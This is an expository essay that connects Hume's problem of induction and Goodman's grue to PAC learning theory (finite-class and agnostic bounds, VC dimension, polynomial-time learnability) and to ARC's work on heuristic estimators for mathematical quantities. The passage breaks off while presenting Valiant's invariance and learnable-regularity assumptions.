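# PAC learning, the problem of induction, and success criteria for heuristic estimators

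## Hume's problem and the corresponding problem for heuristic arguments

The problem of induction is the question of what, if anything, justifies inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. The philosopher David Hume gave it its classic form in 1739 and again, more briefly, in 1748, and philosophers still disagree about whether it has an answer. In the 1980s, computer scientists studying machine learning took up the narrower question of how often and how badly a learning method errs under fixed assumptions. The theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning grew out of that question. More recently, a small group of researchers has encountered a problem in mathematics much like Hume's. Mathematicians often estimate quantities they cannot calculate, using arguments that fall short of proof. The estimates are often good, but nobody has a precise account of what makes such an argument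 good. A program that turned these arguments into estimates would be a heuristic estimator, which raises the question of whether a standard like that of PAC learning could distinguish good estimators from bad ones.

### Hume's dilemma

People expect bread of a certain colour and consistency to nourish them because such bread has nourished them before. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, Hume asks what reasoning leads from the past loaves to the next one. People can't see or feel what makes bread nourishing, so the inference needs a further step, roughly the claim that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Commentators call this claim the Uniformity Principle, and Hume argues that no reasoning could establish it.

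Hume sorts all reasoning into two kinds. Demonstrative reasoning, the kind found in geometry and arithmetic, establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction. It cannot establish the Uniformity Principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. One can clearly conceive of something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other way, but tastes of salt or burns like fire. Probable reasoning concerns matters of fact and draws on experience. Every argument from experience supposes that the future will conform to the past, so using one to support that supposition is "evidently going in a circle". Since Hume recognises no third kind of reasoning, on his account no reasoning can establish the principle.

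The usual modern summary is that a justification of induction must be either deductive, in which case it cannot reach beyond the evidence, or inductive, in which case it is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* notes that this is a little loose, because a deductive argument can conclude that the next loaf will nourish if one of its premises is "all such bread nourishes", though that premise then needs support. The entry instead distinguishes a priori reasoning, which makes no appeal to observation, from empirical reasoning, which does. This distinction matters here because the theorems of learning theory are a priori, so the first horn of Hume's dilemma applies to them directly.

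Hume thought that we expect bread to nourish us because of custom, a kind of natural instinct, and that custom serves people well. He did not advise anyone to give up the expectation. Some scholars read his whole argument as a claim about psychology and not about justification, but most readers have taken it as a case for scepticism.

Two attempts to escape Hume's problem are relevant here. The first is to argue only that the next case will *probably* resemble the earlier ones. Suppose that an urn holds white and black balls in unknown proportion, and that 90 of 100 draws with replacement have come up white. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next ball is white as (90 + 1)/(100 + 2), about 0.89. The calculation is pure mathematics, but it assumes that the draws are independent, that the proportion in the urn stays fixed, and that every proportion was equally likely beforehand.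 Whether such assumptions hold for loaves of bread is a matter of fact, so Hume's question now applies to the assumptions.

The other attempt accepts the circularity. Induction has worked in the past, so by induction it will go on working. Defenders say this circularity is harmless because the argument only *uses* the inductive rule and does not take its conclusion as a premise. But a perverse rule can support itself in the same way. Counterinduction is the rule of expecting the opposite of what has mostly happened. Counterinductive arguments have mostly failed, so by counterinduction they will mostly succeed. The philosopher David Papineau, who defends the inductive justification, concedes that it will not persuade a sceptic or a counterinductivist. Its defenders value it as a consistency check on beliefs that people already hold.

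### Three questions under one name

Hume asked whether anything justifies induction. Writers who discuss "the problem of induction" often mean a different question.

In *The New Riddle of Induction* (1955), Nelson Goodman asked which inductive rules are good ones. He argued that the real problem of induction cannot be to obtain knowledge that nobody can have. People justify a deduction by showing that it conforms to the rules of deductive logic, and he thought inductive inferences should be justified in the same way. But nobody has a comparable set of rules for induction, and Goodman invented the predicate "grue" to show how hard they are to write down. An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before some time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it by then. Every emerald examined before *t* is green, and so is also grue. The rule "Expect more of what you have observed"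 therefore gives equal justification for predicting that emeralds first observed after *t* will be green and that they will be blue. Assuming Hume's principle that the unobserved resembles the observed would not help, because someone would still have to specify in what respect.

A third question is how reliable a given inductive method is, meaning how often it reaches correct conclusions under stated conditions. Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in their *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, hold that justifying inductive methods requires assessing their reliability. Their standard case is a method that picks, from a set of classification rules, the one that makes the fewest errors on the data. If the set is suitably limited, then with enough data the chosen rule very probably has an error rate close to that of the best rule in the set. This holds for any probability distribution over the examples,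 though in the simplest version the data and the new cases must come from the same distribution, and the examples must be independent.

A person can hold a view on one of these questions and none on the others. Someone convinced that Hume was right can still prove the theorem about classification rules, because the theorem assumes that the distribution does not change. Conversely, a proof that a method is reliable under certain conditions does not settle whether anyone has good reason to think those conditions hold. Harman and Kulkarni suggest that a justification of induction should have been about reliability in the first place. A reader can accept every theorem they cite and still reject that claim.

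### Estimates without proof

A twin prime pair consists of two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. Following an exposition by the mathematician Terence Tao, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use twin primes to show how one can estimate what one cannot prove. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number *x* between 1 and N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same is true of *x* + 2. Calculating how often both are prime is extremely difficult. If the two events were independent, however, the probability of both would be the product, 1/ln²N, and there would be about N/ln²N twin prime pairs up to N. That number grows without limit as N grows, so the estimate strongly suggests that there are infinitely many pairs.

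The argument depends on the presumption of independence. If one has estimates for the probabilities of A and B but knows nothing about how they are related, one estimates the probability of both as the product, and revises that estimate if a connection is found. For quantities rather than events, the default estimate for the average of XY is the average of X times the average of Y. A heuristic argument, in this sense, supports an estimate of a mathematical quantity without proving it, and further arguments can overturn the estimate.

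For twin primes, we can find some connections between the primality of *x* and that of *x* + 2. If *x* is an odd prime, then *x* + 2 is also odd, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a random number, so the estimate doubles. If divisibility by 3 were independent for *x* and *x* + 2, the probability that neither is divisible by 3 would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The actual probability is 1/3, because *x* must leave remainder 2, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. The prime 5 contributes a factor of 15/16, and larger primes contribute factors closer to 1. Together, these corrections change the estimate to 2C₂N/ln²N, where C₂, the twin prime constant, is about 0.660. This is roughly 30% higher than the first estimate. It appears to agree with actual counts, though a proof seems very far off.

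The same opening step, applied to *x* and *x* + 1, again yields N/ln²N prime pairs and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Until someone considers divisibility by 2, the reasoning does not distinguish this case from the twin primes.

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways such an estimate can be wrong. The first is chance. For example, the method predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or several is not much cause for concern (there are four, starting with 10,007 and 10,009). The second is defeasibility, meaning that someone may notice a connection that changes the estimate altogether. The method's probabilities measure only chance, so it can assign probability 1 to something false.

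Such a connection can be well hidden. The presumption of independence predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ has about one solution in positive whole numbers with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. There are none. Judged by the count alone, this would look like a chance event with a probability of about one in twenty, which is suspicious but not conclusive. The reason is an algebraic identity that builds a larger solution out of any given one. Every large solution would have to arise from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The heuristic works better on a related equation. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, but the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

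### A circuit with three inputs

The presumption is easier to inspect in a boolean circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. The task is to estimate the probability that the circuit outputs 1 when a separate fair coin flip sets each input. Christiano and colleagues work through a circuit with three inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃, in which two AND gates feed a final XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The following wiring has the behaviour they report. The left AND gate combines s = z₁ XOR z₃ with "z₁ OR z₂", and the right one combines s with "z₂ OR z₃".

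| z₁ z₂ z₃ | Left AND | Right AND | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 1 in two of the eight equally likely cases, so the true probability is 2/8.

The simplest estimating algorithm goes through the circuit gate by gate and presumes that the two bits entering each gate are independent. Each input is 1 with probability 1/2, and so is s. Each OR gate gets an estimate of 1 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4, and each AND gate gets 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. For the final XOR, the algorithm adds the probabilities of the two cases in which exactly one AND gate is 1, which gives (3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64, nearly twice the true value.

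The calculation was correct up to the last gate, since each AND gate outputs 1 in three cases out of eight. But both gates depend on s, so they tend to be 1 together. Both are 1 in 2/8 of the cases, compared with 9/64 if they were independent. An argument that accounted for this overlap would give the exact value, 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 2/8 = 2/8.

One can check all eight cases for a circuit with three inputs, but not all 2²⁵⁶ cases for a circuit with 256. The obvious alternative is to run the circuit on random inputs and estimate the probability from the results. This works well for ordinary probabilities but badly for tiny ones, because telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take around 2²⁵⁶ samples. Sampling is also the kind of induction Hume discussed, since it assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The gate-by-gate estimate is calculated from the structure of the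 circuit and doesn't need that assumption. Christiano and colleagues call such estimates deductive, but admit that they cannot formally define the distinction between deductive and inductive estimates.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a general heuristic estimator, an efficient algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of heuristic arguments about it and returns a best guess at the expression's value. The estimator is modelled on the proof verifier, a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and either accepts the proof or returns no verdict. The estimator, however, always returns a number, even when it has no arguments. It takes a *set* of arguments because any one of them may need correcting by another. A later ARC research update illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101, 102 and so on up to 120. With no arguments,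 the sensible estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A calculation showing that the first digit is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5, and another showing that the second is 4 should bring it back to 90. ARC is interested in such programs mainly because it hopes to estimate the behaviour of neural networks from their internal structure. Both the original paper and the update left open whether an efficient estimator can handle the arguments that mathematicians find convincing without also accepting bad ones.

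### What would count as success

The evidence that heuristic arguments work is a track record that rests on subjective judgment. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a heuristic argument they would find convincing for more than 75% of the conjectures. They caution against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal definition they could not guard against their own bias or tell how often one can argue just as convincingly for something false.

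A valid argument can move an estimate further from the truth, so requiring every valid argument to improve the estimate would be too strict. Suppose that A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and that the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chose valid arguments in order to mislead the estimator could usually do so.

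Trying to justify the presumption of independence in general leads to something close to Hume's dilemma. No proof can show that it always gives good estimates, because consecutive primes are a counterexample. Restricting the claim to cases in which nobody has noticed a connection doesn't help, because consecutive primes were such a case until somebody noticed one. The remaining argument is that the presumption has mostly worked, but this is an inductive argument and has whatever weakness Hume found in those. Goodman's difficulty also has a counterpart. Christiano and colleagues observe that if one treats the primes as a random set except for properties someone has proved about them, one can reach any conclusion by choosing which properties to include.

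The two problems differ in why the answer is unknown. We cannot observe the future, and on Hume's account, whether the next loaf of bread will nourish us does not follow from anything already settled. The number of twin primes below N, by contrast, follows from the definition of a prime, so it is what Hume called a relation of ideas and could be found by counting. A heuristic estimator is used when there is not enough time to do the calculation. An answer to one problem would therefore not automatically answer the other. In both cases, though, a method looks reasonable and often works, but there is no agreed statement of what counts as success.

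One way to supply such a statement is to use a relativized success criterion, which defines success relative to fixed assumptions. For example, the manufacturer of a bathroom scale can promise that on a hard, level floor, for loads between 10 and 150 kilograms, at least 95 readings in 100 will fall within 200 grams of the true weight, though not that the scale will be right however it is used. A buyer can test this promise and use it to compare two scales, but it doesn't cover a scale on carpet, and it doesn't establish that the bathroom floor is level. PAC learning sets a standard of this form for learning methods, and its fixed assumptions are a set of candidate rules and an unknown but unchanging source of examples. For heuristic estimators, somebody still has to choose what to hold fixed, whether a population of expressions to be right about on average, a limit on computing time, or a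 rival method to beat.

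## How the PAC guarantee works and how it is proved

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave the first version of the PAC standard for learning methods in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Computability theory had grown out of precise models of mechanical calculation, and he wanted an equally precise model of learning. He counted a program as learned if a machine acquired it without being explicitly programmed. He considered only programs that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an animal is an elephant, from a list of true-or-false variables.

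Valiant calls a class of such programs learnable if a single algorithm works for every unknown program f in the class, whatever the frequencies of the cases in which f answers yes. The algorithm draws these cases at random, according to their frequencies. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, it finds a program g in the class that never answers yes where f does not and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the cases where f answers yes. The user chooses h, and the running time may grow only polynomially in h, the size of f and the number of variables.

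### The definition and its quantifiers

Later authors split h into two numbers, which Valiant had said would be more precise. They also let the learner see examples of both kinds and make mistakes in both directions. The name came later too: Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, traces "pac-learning" to a 1988 paper by Dana Angluin and Philip Laird. The version in the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), *Understanding Machine Learning*, which leaves running time aside, comes to this:

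A hypothesis class H is PAC learnable if there are a learning algorithm and a function m(ε, δ) such that the algorithm, given at least m(ε, δ) labeled examples, has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a rule with error at most ε. The examples are drawn independently from a distribution D over the inputs and labeled by a target rule f in H. The same algorithm and the same function m must work for every D, every f in H, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1.

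The error of a rule is the probability that it disagrees with f on a fresh input from D. The learner is given H, ε and δ, but not D or f.

The order of the clauses matters. The algorithm and the sample size come first, so the designer must fix both before anyone picks a distribution D or a target f, and they must work for every distribution and every target in the class. If the designer could choose the algorithm after seeing the target, learning would be trivial, because for every f there is a program that ignores the examples and prints f. If the sample size could depend on D, the learner could not determine when to stop collecting examples.

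In *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 15*, Aaronson contrasts this with the Bayesian approach, which starts by assigning a probability to each way the world might be. PAC learning doesn't require these probabilities, only a set of possible worlds and a method that does tolerably well in the worst of them. Aaronson summarizes this as "take Murphy's Law as your epistemic axiom". The guarantee holds even for the worst target and the worst distribution, but only for most of the samples that this distribution might produce.

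Valiant imagines an urn with a very large number of marbles and asks how many draws will reveal almost all the kinds of marble in it. If every marble is of a different kind, no small sample reveals much. If there are only S kinds, 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough, whatever the proportions. With 50 kinds and h = 100, that is 10,921 draws, after which there is a better than 99% chance that the kinds still unseen make up less than 1% of the urn. This works because, as long as the unseen kinds make up at least 1% of the urn, each draw has at least a 1% chance of revealing a new one, and that can happen only 50 times. The argument assumes a limit on the number of kinds, whereas Laplace's rule of succession assumed that every proportion of white balls was equally likely beforehand.

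### What ε and δ allow for

The two parameters cover different failures. In the running example of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, a visitor to a Pacific island has never eaten a papaya and wants to predict from colour and softness which ones will taste good. Suppose 70% of the island's papayas are tasty. The first five the visitor tries could still all be bad, with a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400, and a sensible person might then conclude that papayas are never tasty. No method can rule out samples like that, and δ is the probability allowed for them.

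The allowance ε is needed even when the sample is representative. A few hundred papayas will probably include none of a variety that turns up once in ten thousand, so the visitor's rule may be wrong about it. Such a mistake adds little to the error, because the error weights each input by how often it occurs.

Before anyone draws a sample, the probability of drawing one on which the method fails is at most δ. δ is easily misread as the probability that the rule the visitor ended up with is a bad one. As Sterkenburg notes, the guarantee strictly implies nothing about that particular rule, except that a reliable method selected it.

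### Why the learner needs a restricted class

The obvious way to use a sample is to pick a rule that makes the fewest errors on it, which is Harman and Kulkarni's standard method. Learning theorists call this empirical risk minimization, where "empirical risk" means the error rate on the sample.

Empirical risk minimization can fail badly when the rules are unrestricted. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that gives each papaya in the sample its correct label and calls every other papaya bad. This rule makes no errors on the sample, so empirical risk minimization may select it. But if colour and softness vary continuously and half of all papayas are tasty, a new papaya will almost never match one in the sample exactly. The rule will therefore call nearly every new papaya bad and be wrong half the time.

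The remedy is to fix a hypothesis class before seeing the data and choose only from it. The visitor might consider only rules of the form "tasty if the colour is between these two shades and the softness between these two values", which are rectangles on a chart of colour against softness. Experience with other fruit makes such rules plausible. Whether the restriction prevents memorizing depends on the class. The simplest case to prove is a class with finitely many rules.

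### The proof for a finite class

In the realizable case, one of the |H| rules in H is the target, which has zero error. Since the target makes no errors on the sample, empirical risk minimization returns a rule that also makes none. A rule is called bad if its error is greater than ε. The learner can fail only if a bad rule happens to get every example in the sample right.

1. A bad rule gets a single random example right with probability less than 1 − ε.
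2. The examples are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and a bad rule gets all m of them right with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. Since 1 − ε is never greater than e^(−ε), that probability is also less than e^(−εm).
4. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them gets every example right is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
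5. This is no more than δ as long as m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

The last line does not depend on the distribution D, so one sample size works for all distributions. Which rules are bad does depend on D, but step 1 uses only the fact that each example drawn from D has at least an ε chance of contradicting any given rule that is bad under D.

Step 4 does not rely on the presumption of independence. Two similar bad rules will tend to get the same examples right, so their successes are not independent. The union bound holds however the successes are related, though when they overlap it overestimates the chance that at least one bad rule gets every example right. The proof assumes independence only in step 2, as a premise about how the examples were collected.

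Step 3 also loosens the bound slightly. A reader of Aaronson's lecture solved |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ = δ directly for m, got a different formula, and asked how the two could be the same. They are only approximately the same, because ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small.

### Conjunctions over 20 variables

A conjunction is a rule that answers yes when every condition on a list holds, where each condition requires one variable to be true or one variable to be false. With 20 variables, each variable can appear in the list as "true", appear as "false" or not appear at all, which gives 3²⁰ rules, or about 3.5 billion. (A list that requires the same variable to be both true and false never answers yes. That adds one more rule, which makes no practical difference.)

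The natural logarithm of 3²⁰ is about 21.97. For an error of at most 0.05 with probability at least 0.99, we add ln(1/0.01), which is about 4.61, and divide by 0.05. The bound is (21.97 + 4.61)/0.05, which rounds up to 532 examples. With 532 examples, a single bad conjunction has less than a 3 in a trillion chance of getting every example right, and even 3.5 billion such chances add up to less than 1%. Without the approximation in step 3, the answer would be 519.

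There are 2²⁰ possible inputs, a little over a million, and the learner gets 95% of new cases right after seeing at most 532 of them. This works only because the target is a conjunction. If the class contained every possible yes-or-no rule on 20 variables, |H| would be 2 raised to the power 2²⁰, and the same formula would require about 14.5 million examples, roughly 14 times the number of distinct inputs.

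The learner doesn't need to check 3.5 billion rules either. It can start with all 40 conditions and delete every one that a positive example violates. In a three-variable case from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's exercises, the target is "x₁ is true and x₂ is false". The positive example (1, 0, 1) removes "x₁ false", "x₂ true" and "x₃ false" from the six starting conditions. The positive example (1, 0, 0) then removes "x₃ true", which leaves exactly the target.

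Every positive example satisfies all of the target's conditions, so the learner never deletes any of them. Its final list therefore contains all of the target's conditions, and perhaps some others, so its only possible error is to answer no when the correct answer is yes. This is the one-sided error in Valiant's definition. It also means that the list correctly rejects every negative example, even though the learner never looks at any.

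### When no rule in the class is perfect

Few real problems have a perfect rule. Two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, and then no rule based on colour and softness gets both right. The agnostic version of the definition drops the realizable assumption. D becomes a joint distribution over inputs and labels, and the learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is at most ε greater than that of the best rule in the class. If ε is 5% and the best conjunction is wrong 30% of the time, the learner succeeds when it finds one that is wrong at most 35% of the time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit David Haussler with formalizing this version in 1992.

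The earlier proof no longer works, because even a good rule may now make errors on the sample, so one mistake does not eliminate a rule. The learner has to compare error rates that it can only estimate from the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, for one rule fixed in advance, the probability that its error rate on m independent examples differs from its true error rate by more than t is at most 2e^(−2mt²).

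By the union bound, the probability that any rule in H has a sample error more than t away from its true error is at most 2|H|e^(−2mt²). With t = ε/2, this probability is at most δ when m ≥ (2/ε²)(ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's sample error is within ε/2 of its true error. In that case, the chosen rule's true error is at most ε/2 above its sample error. Its sample error is no higher than the best rule's, because the learner chose the rule with the lowest sample error. The best rule's sample error is in turn at most ε/2 above its true error, so the chosen rule's true error is within ε of the best rule's.

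The proof requires the error estimates for all the rules to be accurate at once, which is called uniform convergence. Applying the law of large numbers to one rule is not enough, because the learner picks its rule after seeing the sample and tends to pick one whose error on the sample is lower than its true error.

For conjunctions over 20 variables, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the agnostic bound is about 21,800 examples, about 41 times the realizable bound. The table shows how both bounds grow as ε and δ shrink.

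| Allowed error ε | Allowed failure δ | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 532 | 21,817 |
| 0.05 | 0.000001 | 716 | 29,185 |
| 0.025 | 0.01 | 1,064 | 87,266 |

Making failure ten thousand times rarer takes about a third more examples, because the sample size depends on δ only through its logarithm. Halving ε doubles the number of examples needed in the realizable case and quadruples it in the agnostic case. In the realizable case, the learner can reject a bad rule at its first mistake, which takes around 1/ε examples to appear. In the agnostic case, the learner has to distinguish an error rate of, say, 30% from one of 35%, and the noise in an estimated rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

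### Infinite classes

Both bounds depend on the number of rules, so neither applies to the papaya rectangles, whose edges can lie anywhere. Those rectangles are still learnable, as Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989) prove in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. Their example is a man of "medium build", defined as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner isn't given these limits. It receives the height and weight of each man in a sample, labelled as medium build or not, and returns the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples.

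This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so the learner errs only in the margin between the two. The proof uses four strips, one along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, each just wide enough to have probability ε/4. If the sample contains a man from each strip, the margin lies within the strips and the error is at most ε. The probability that m examples all miss a given strip is at most (1 − ε/4)ᵐ, so by the union bound the probability that they miss any of the four is at most 4e^(−εm/4). With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 480 examples are enough, although the class is infinite and the proof assumes nothing about how height and weight are related.

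That argument is specific to rectangles. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had already found a measure that applies to any class of yes-or-no rules around 1970. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of any size.

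In the class of intervals on a line, each rule labels the points inside some interval "yes" and all other points "no". For any two points, some interval contains neither, only the left one, only the right one, or both, so the class shatters them. It cannot shatter three points, because any interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The VC dimension is therefore 2.

A half-plane rule answers yes on one side of a straight line. If three points form a triangle, a line can separate any one of them from the other two or leave all three on the same side, which accounts for all eight labellings. Half-planes cannot produce every labelling of any four points. If three of the points lie on one line, a half-plane, like an interval, cannot contain the outer two without the middle one. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from them. Otherwise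 the points form a four-sided figure, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. So the VC dimension is 3, and for half-spaces in n dimensions it is n + 1.

In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this does not hold in general. Sterkenburg discusses the standard counterexample, a family of sine curves with a single parameter a, which labels x "yes" if sin(ax) is positive and "no" otherwise. Its VC dimension is infinite because, for any number of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, every possible labelling is produced by some value of a. That value is π times a sum that starts at 1 and adds 10 if the first point is labelled no, 100 if the second is, 1,000 if the third is, and so on. For the labels no, yes, no, this gives a = 1011π. At 0.1, ax is 101.1π, which is equivalent to 1.1π, so the sine is negative. At 0.01 it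 is 10.11π, equivalent to 0.11π, so the sine is positive. At 0.001 it is 1.011π, so the sine is negative again.

### Which classes are learnable

A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis linked VC dimension to uniform convergence in 1971, and Blumer and colleagues connected it to Valiant's definition of PAC learning, subject to a mild technical condition on the class. The equivalence also holds in the agnostic setting, and in both settings, if any learner succeeds on a class, empirical risk minimization does too.

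The proof that an infinite VC dimension rules out learning is short. Suppose that a class shatters d points, and let D pick each of them equally often. After m examples the learner has seen at most m of the points. Since the class contains every labelling of the d points, exactly half of the targets that fit the data say yes at any given unseen point, and half say no. Whatever the learner predicts there, it is wrong for half of them. Its error, averaged over the possible targets, is therefore at least (d − m)/2d. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any sample size m there is a shattered set of 2m points, and the average error is at least 1/4. Some target must be at least as bad as the average, so no sample size is enough. (The no-free-lunch theorem comes from the same argument when the class contains every possible rule.)

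Conversely, a finite VC dimension limits how many labellings the class can produce on a sample. Intervals can produce only 5,051 of the roughly 10³⁰ labellings of 100 points on a line, because the points labelled yes must be consecutive. A class of VC dimension d can produce at most about mᵈ labellings of m points, a number that grows far more slowly than 2ᵐ. The union bound can therefore run over labellings instead of rules, even when the class is infinite.

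Counting labellings of the sample is not enough, because two rules that agree on the whole sample may have very different errors elsewhere. The standard solution is to imagine a second sample of the same size, m. A bad rule that makes no errors on the first sample will probably make several, say k, on the second. But both samples come from the same source, so every division of the combined 2m points into two halves is equally likely, and the probability that all k errors fall in the second half is at most 2^(−k). For a bad rule, k is typically around εm, so this probability shrinks exponentially as m grows. The number of ways the rules can label the 2m points grows only polynomially, so the product of the two tends to zero.

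In the realizable case, Blumer and colleagues show that a learner can meet the PAC guarantee by taking the larger of (4/ε)log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)log₂(13/ε) examples and returning any rule in the class that fits them all. For intervals, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that means 2,568 examples. They also prove that no learner can meet the guarantee with fewer than 88, because a distribution could put 5% of its probability on a single informative point that a smaller sample would miss more than 1% of the time. The gap between 88 and 2,568 is typical of general bounds. For the height-and-weight rectangles, whose VC dimension is 4, the general formula gives 5,135 examples, while the direct argument needed 480.

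The VC dimension can also give a better bound than counting the rules when the class is finite. For example, at least 2^(n(n−1)/2) rules on n true-or-false variables correspond to half-spaces, so the bound based on the number of rules grows with n². Their VC dimension is at most n + 1, so the bound based on it grows only in proportion to n. In the agnostic case, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are necessary and sufficient, up to constant factors, for a class of VC dimension d.

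### The demand for polynomial running time

The results so far cover how many examples a learner needs, but not how long it takes to find a good rule in the class. Valiant required limits on both. With 100 variables, the finite-class bound for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 is only 2,290 examples, but there are 3¹⁰⁰ conjunctions, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is too many to test one by one. Deleting violated conditions takes at most 200 checks per example, or 458,000 in all.

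Valiant proved that the same method can learn a larger family of rules. Each rule in this family is a list of clauses that must all hold. A clause contains up to k conditions and holds if at least one of them does ("it has a trunk or it has tusks"). The learner starts with every possible clause and deletes any that a positive example fails to satisfy. With t variables there are fewer than (2t)^(k+1) possible clauses, so the running time is polynomial for any fixed k. Valiant gives the example of a robot that has discovered such a rule for recognizing elephants and can teach it to all the other robots just by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears. He did not know whether a polynomial method exists when clauses can be any length, and he took evidence from cryptography to suggest that some rules are easy to compute but infeasible to learn.

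Blumer and colleagues showed that a family of classes, one for each number of dimensions n, is learnable in polynomial time by a learner that returns rules from the class itself if and only if it meets two conditions. The VC dimension must grow polynomially with n, and there must be a polynomial-time algorithm, possibly randomized, for finding a rule in the class that fits a given sample. Half-spaces meet both conditions. They meet the second because finding a line or plane that separates the positive from the negative examples is a linear programming problem, which can be solved in polynomial time.

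They also relax the definition by letting the sample size depend on the complexity of the target. The class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension, so it is not learnable under the strict definition, which requires a single sample size that works for every target. But when the target is a union of s intervals, a practical algorithm finds a good approximation from a sample whose size depends on s. Valiant's original definition already allowed for cases like this because it let the learner take longer over larger programs.

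### What the guarantee takes as given

The proofs assume that the examples are drawn independently and that the learner's later cases come from the same distribution as the sample. The multiplication in step 2 requires independence. In an extreme case that Aaronson gives, the data are one randomly chosen example repeated many times, and the learner learns nothing from the repetitions. The requirement of a single distribution can be relaxed somewhat. In an exercise in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book, the distribution changes from one example to the next while the target stays fixed and the draws stay independent, and the same bound |H|e^(−εm) then applies to the error averaged over all the distributions that supplied the sample. The bound does not cover a distribution that supplied none of the sample. The proofs do not establish whether anyone can have good reason to believe these assumptions,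 so Hume's question still applies to them.

The class has to be fixed before anyone looks at the data. If a researcher tries several classes on the same sample and reports the one that fits best, |H| should count the rules in all of those classes and in any others she would have tried had the data looked different.

A class can be learnable even if all its rules are poor. A class whose only member is the rule "every papaya is tasty" is learnable in the agnostic sense from no examples, because the learner always returns the best rule in the class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David divide a learner's error into two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best rule in the class, and the estimation error is the additional error from choosing a rule based on a finite sample. The theorems limit only the estimation error. Enlarging the class tends to reduce the approximation error but increase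 the number of examples needed to keep the estimation error low. The right balance depends on what the person choosing the class already knows about papayas.

The basic version of the guarantee measures success by counting all mistakes equally, so calling a bad papaya tasty is as serious as calling a tasty one bad. The agnostic bound above also holds unchanged for any other loss between 0 and 1. But the expected loss still weights each case by how often D produces it, so a rule can satisfy the guarantee and be wrong about every case that D produces rarely or never. Valiant regarded this as a merit, because a teacher and a learner need to agree only on the inputs that occur naturally. He thought arguments about unnatural hypothetical cases might be meaningless.

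## The view that PAC learning answers the question worth asking

Hume asked for a reason to expect that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Several people who work with PAC learning think it is more useful to ask what must be true of the world, and of the rules under consideration, for learning from examples to succeed. They think people can state their assumptions, prove what follows from them, and get on with learning without first answering Hume or proving that nature is uniform.

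### What the defenders claim

Valiant returned to induction in his 2013 book *Probably Approximately Correct*, where he names two assumptions that learning depends on. The invariance assumption is that learners apply what they have learned under the same conditions in which they learned it. In the formal theory, this means that the sample and the later cases come from the same distribution. The learnable regularity assumption is that the examples follow a pattern that a learner can find with a feasible amount of data and computing time. The existence of a pattern is not enough, because a good cipher follows an exact rule that an eavesdropper who sees only its output cannot work out in any reasonable time.

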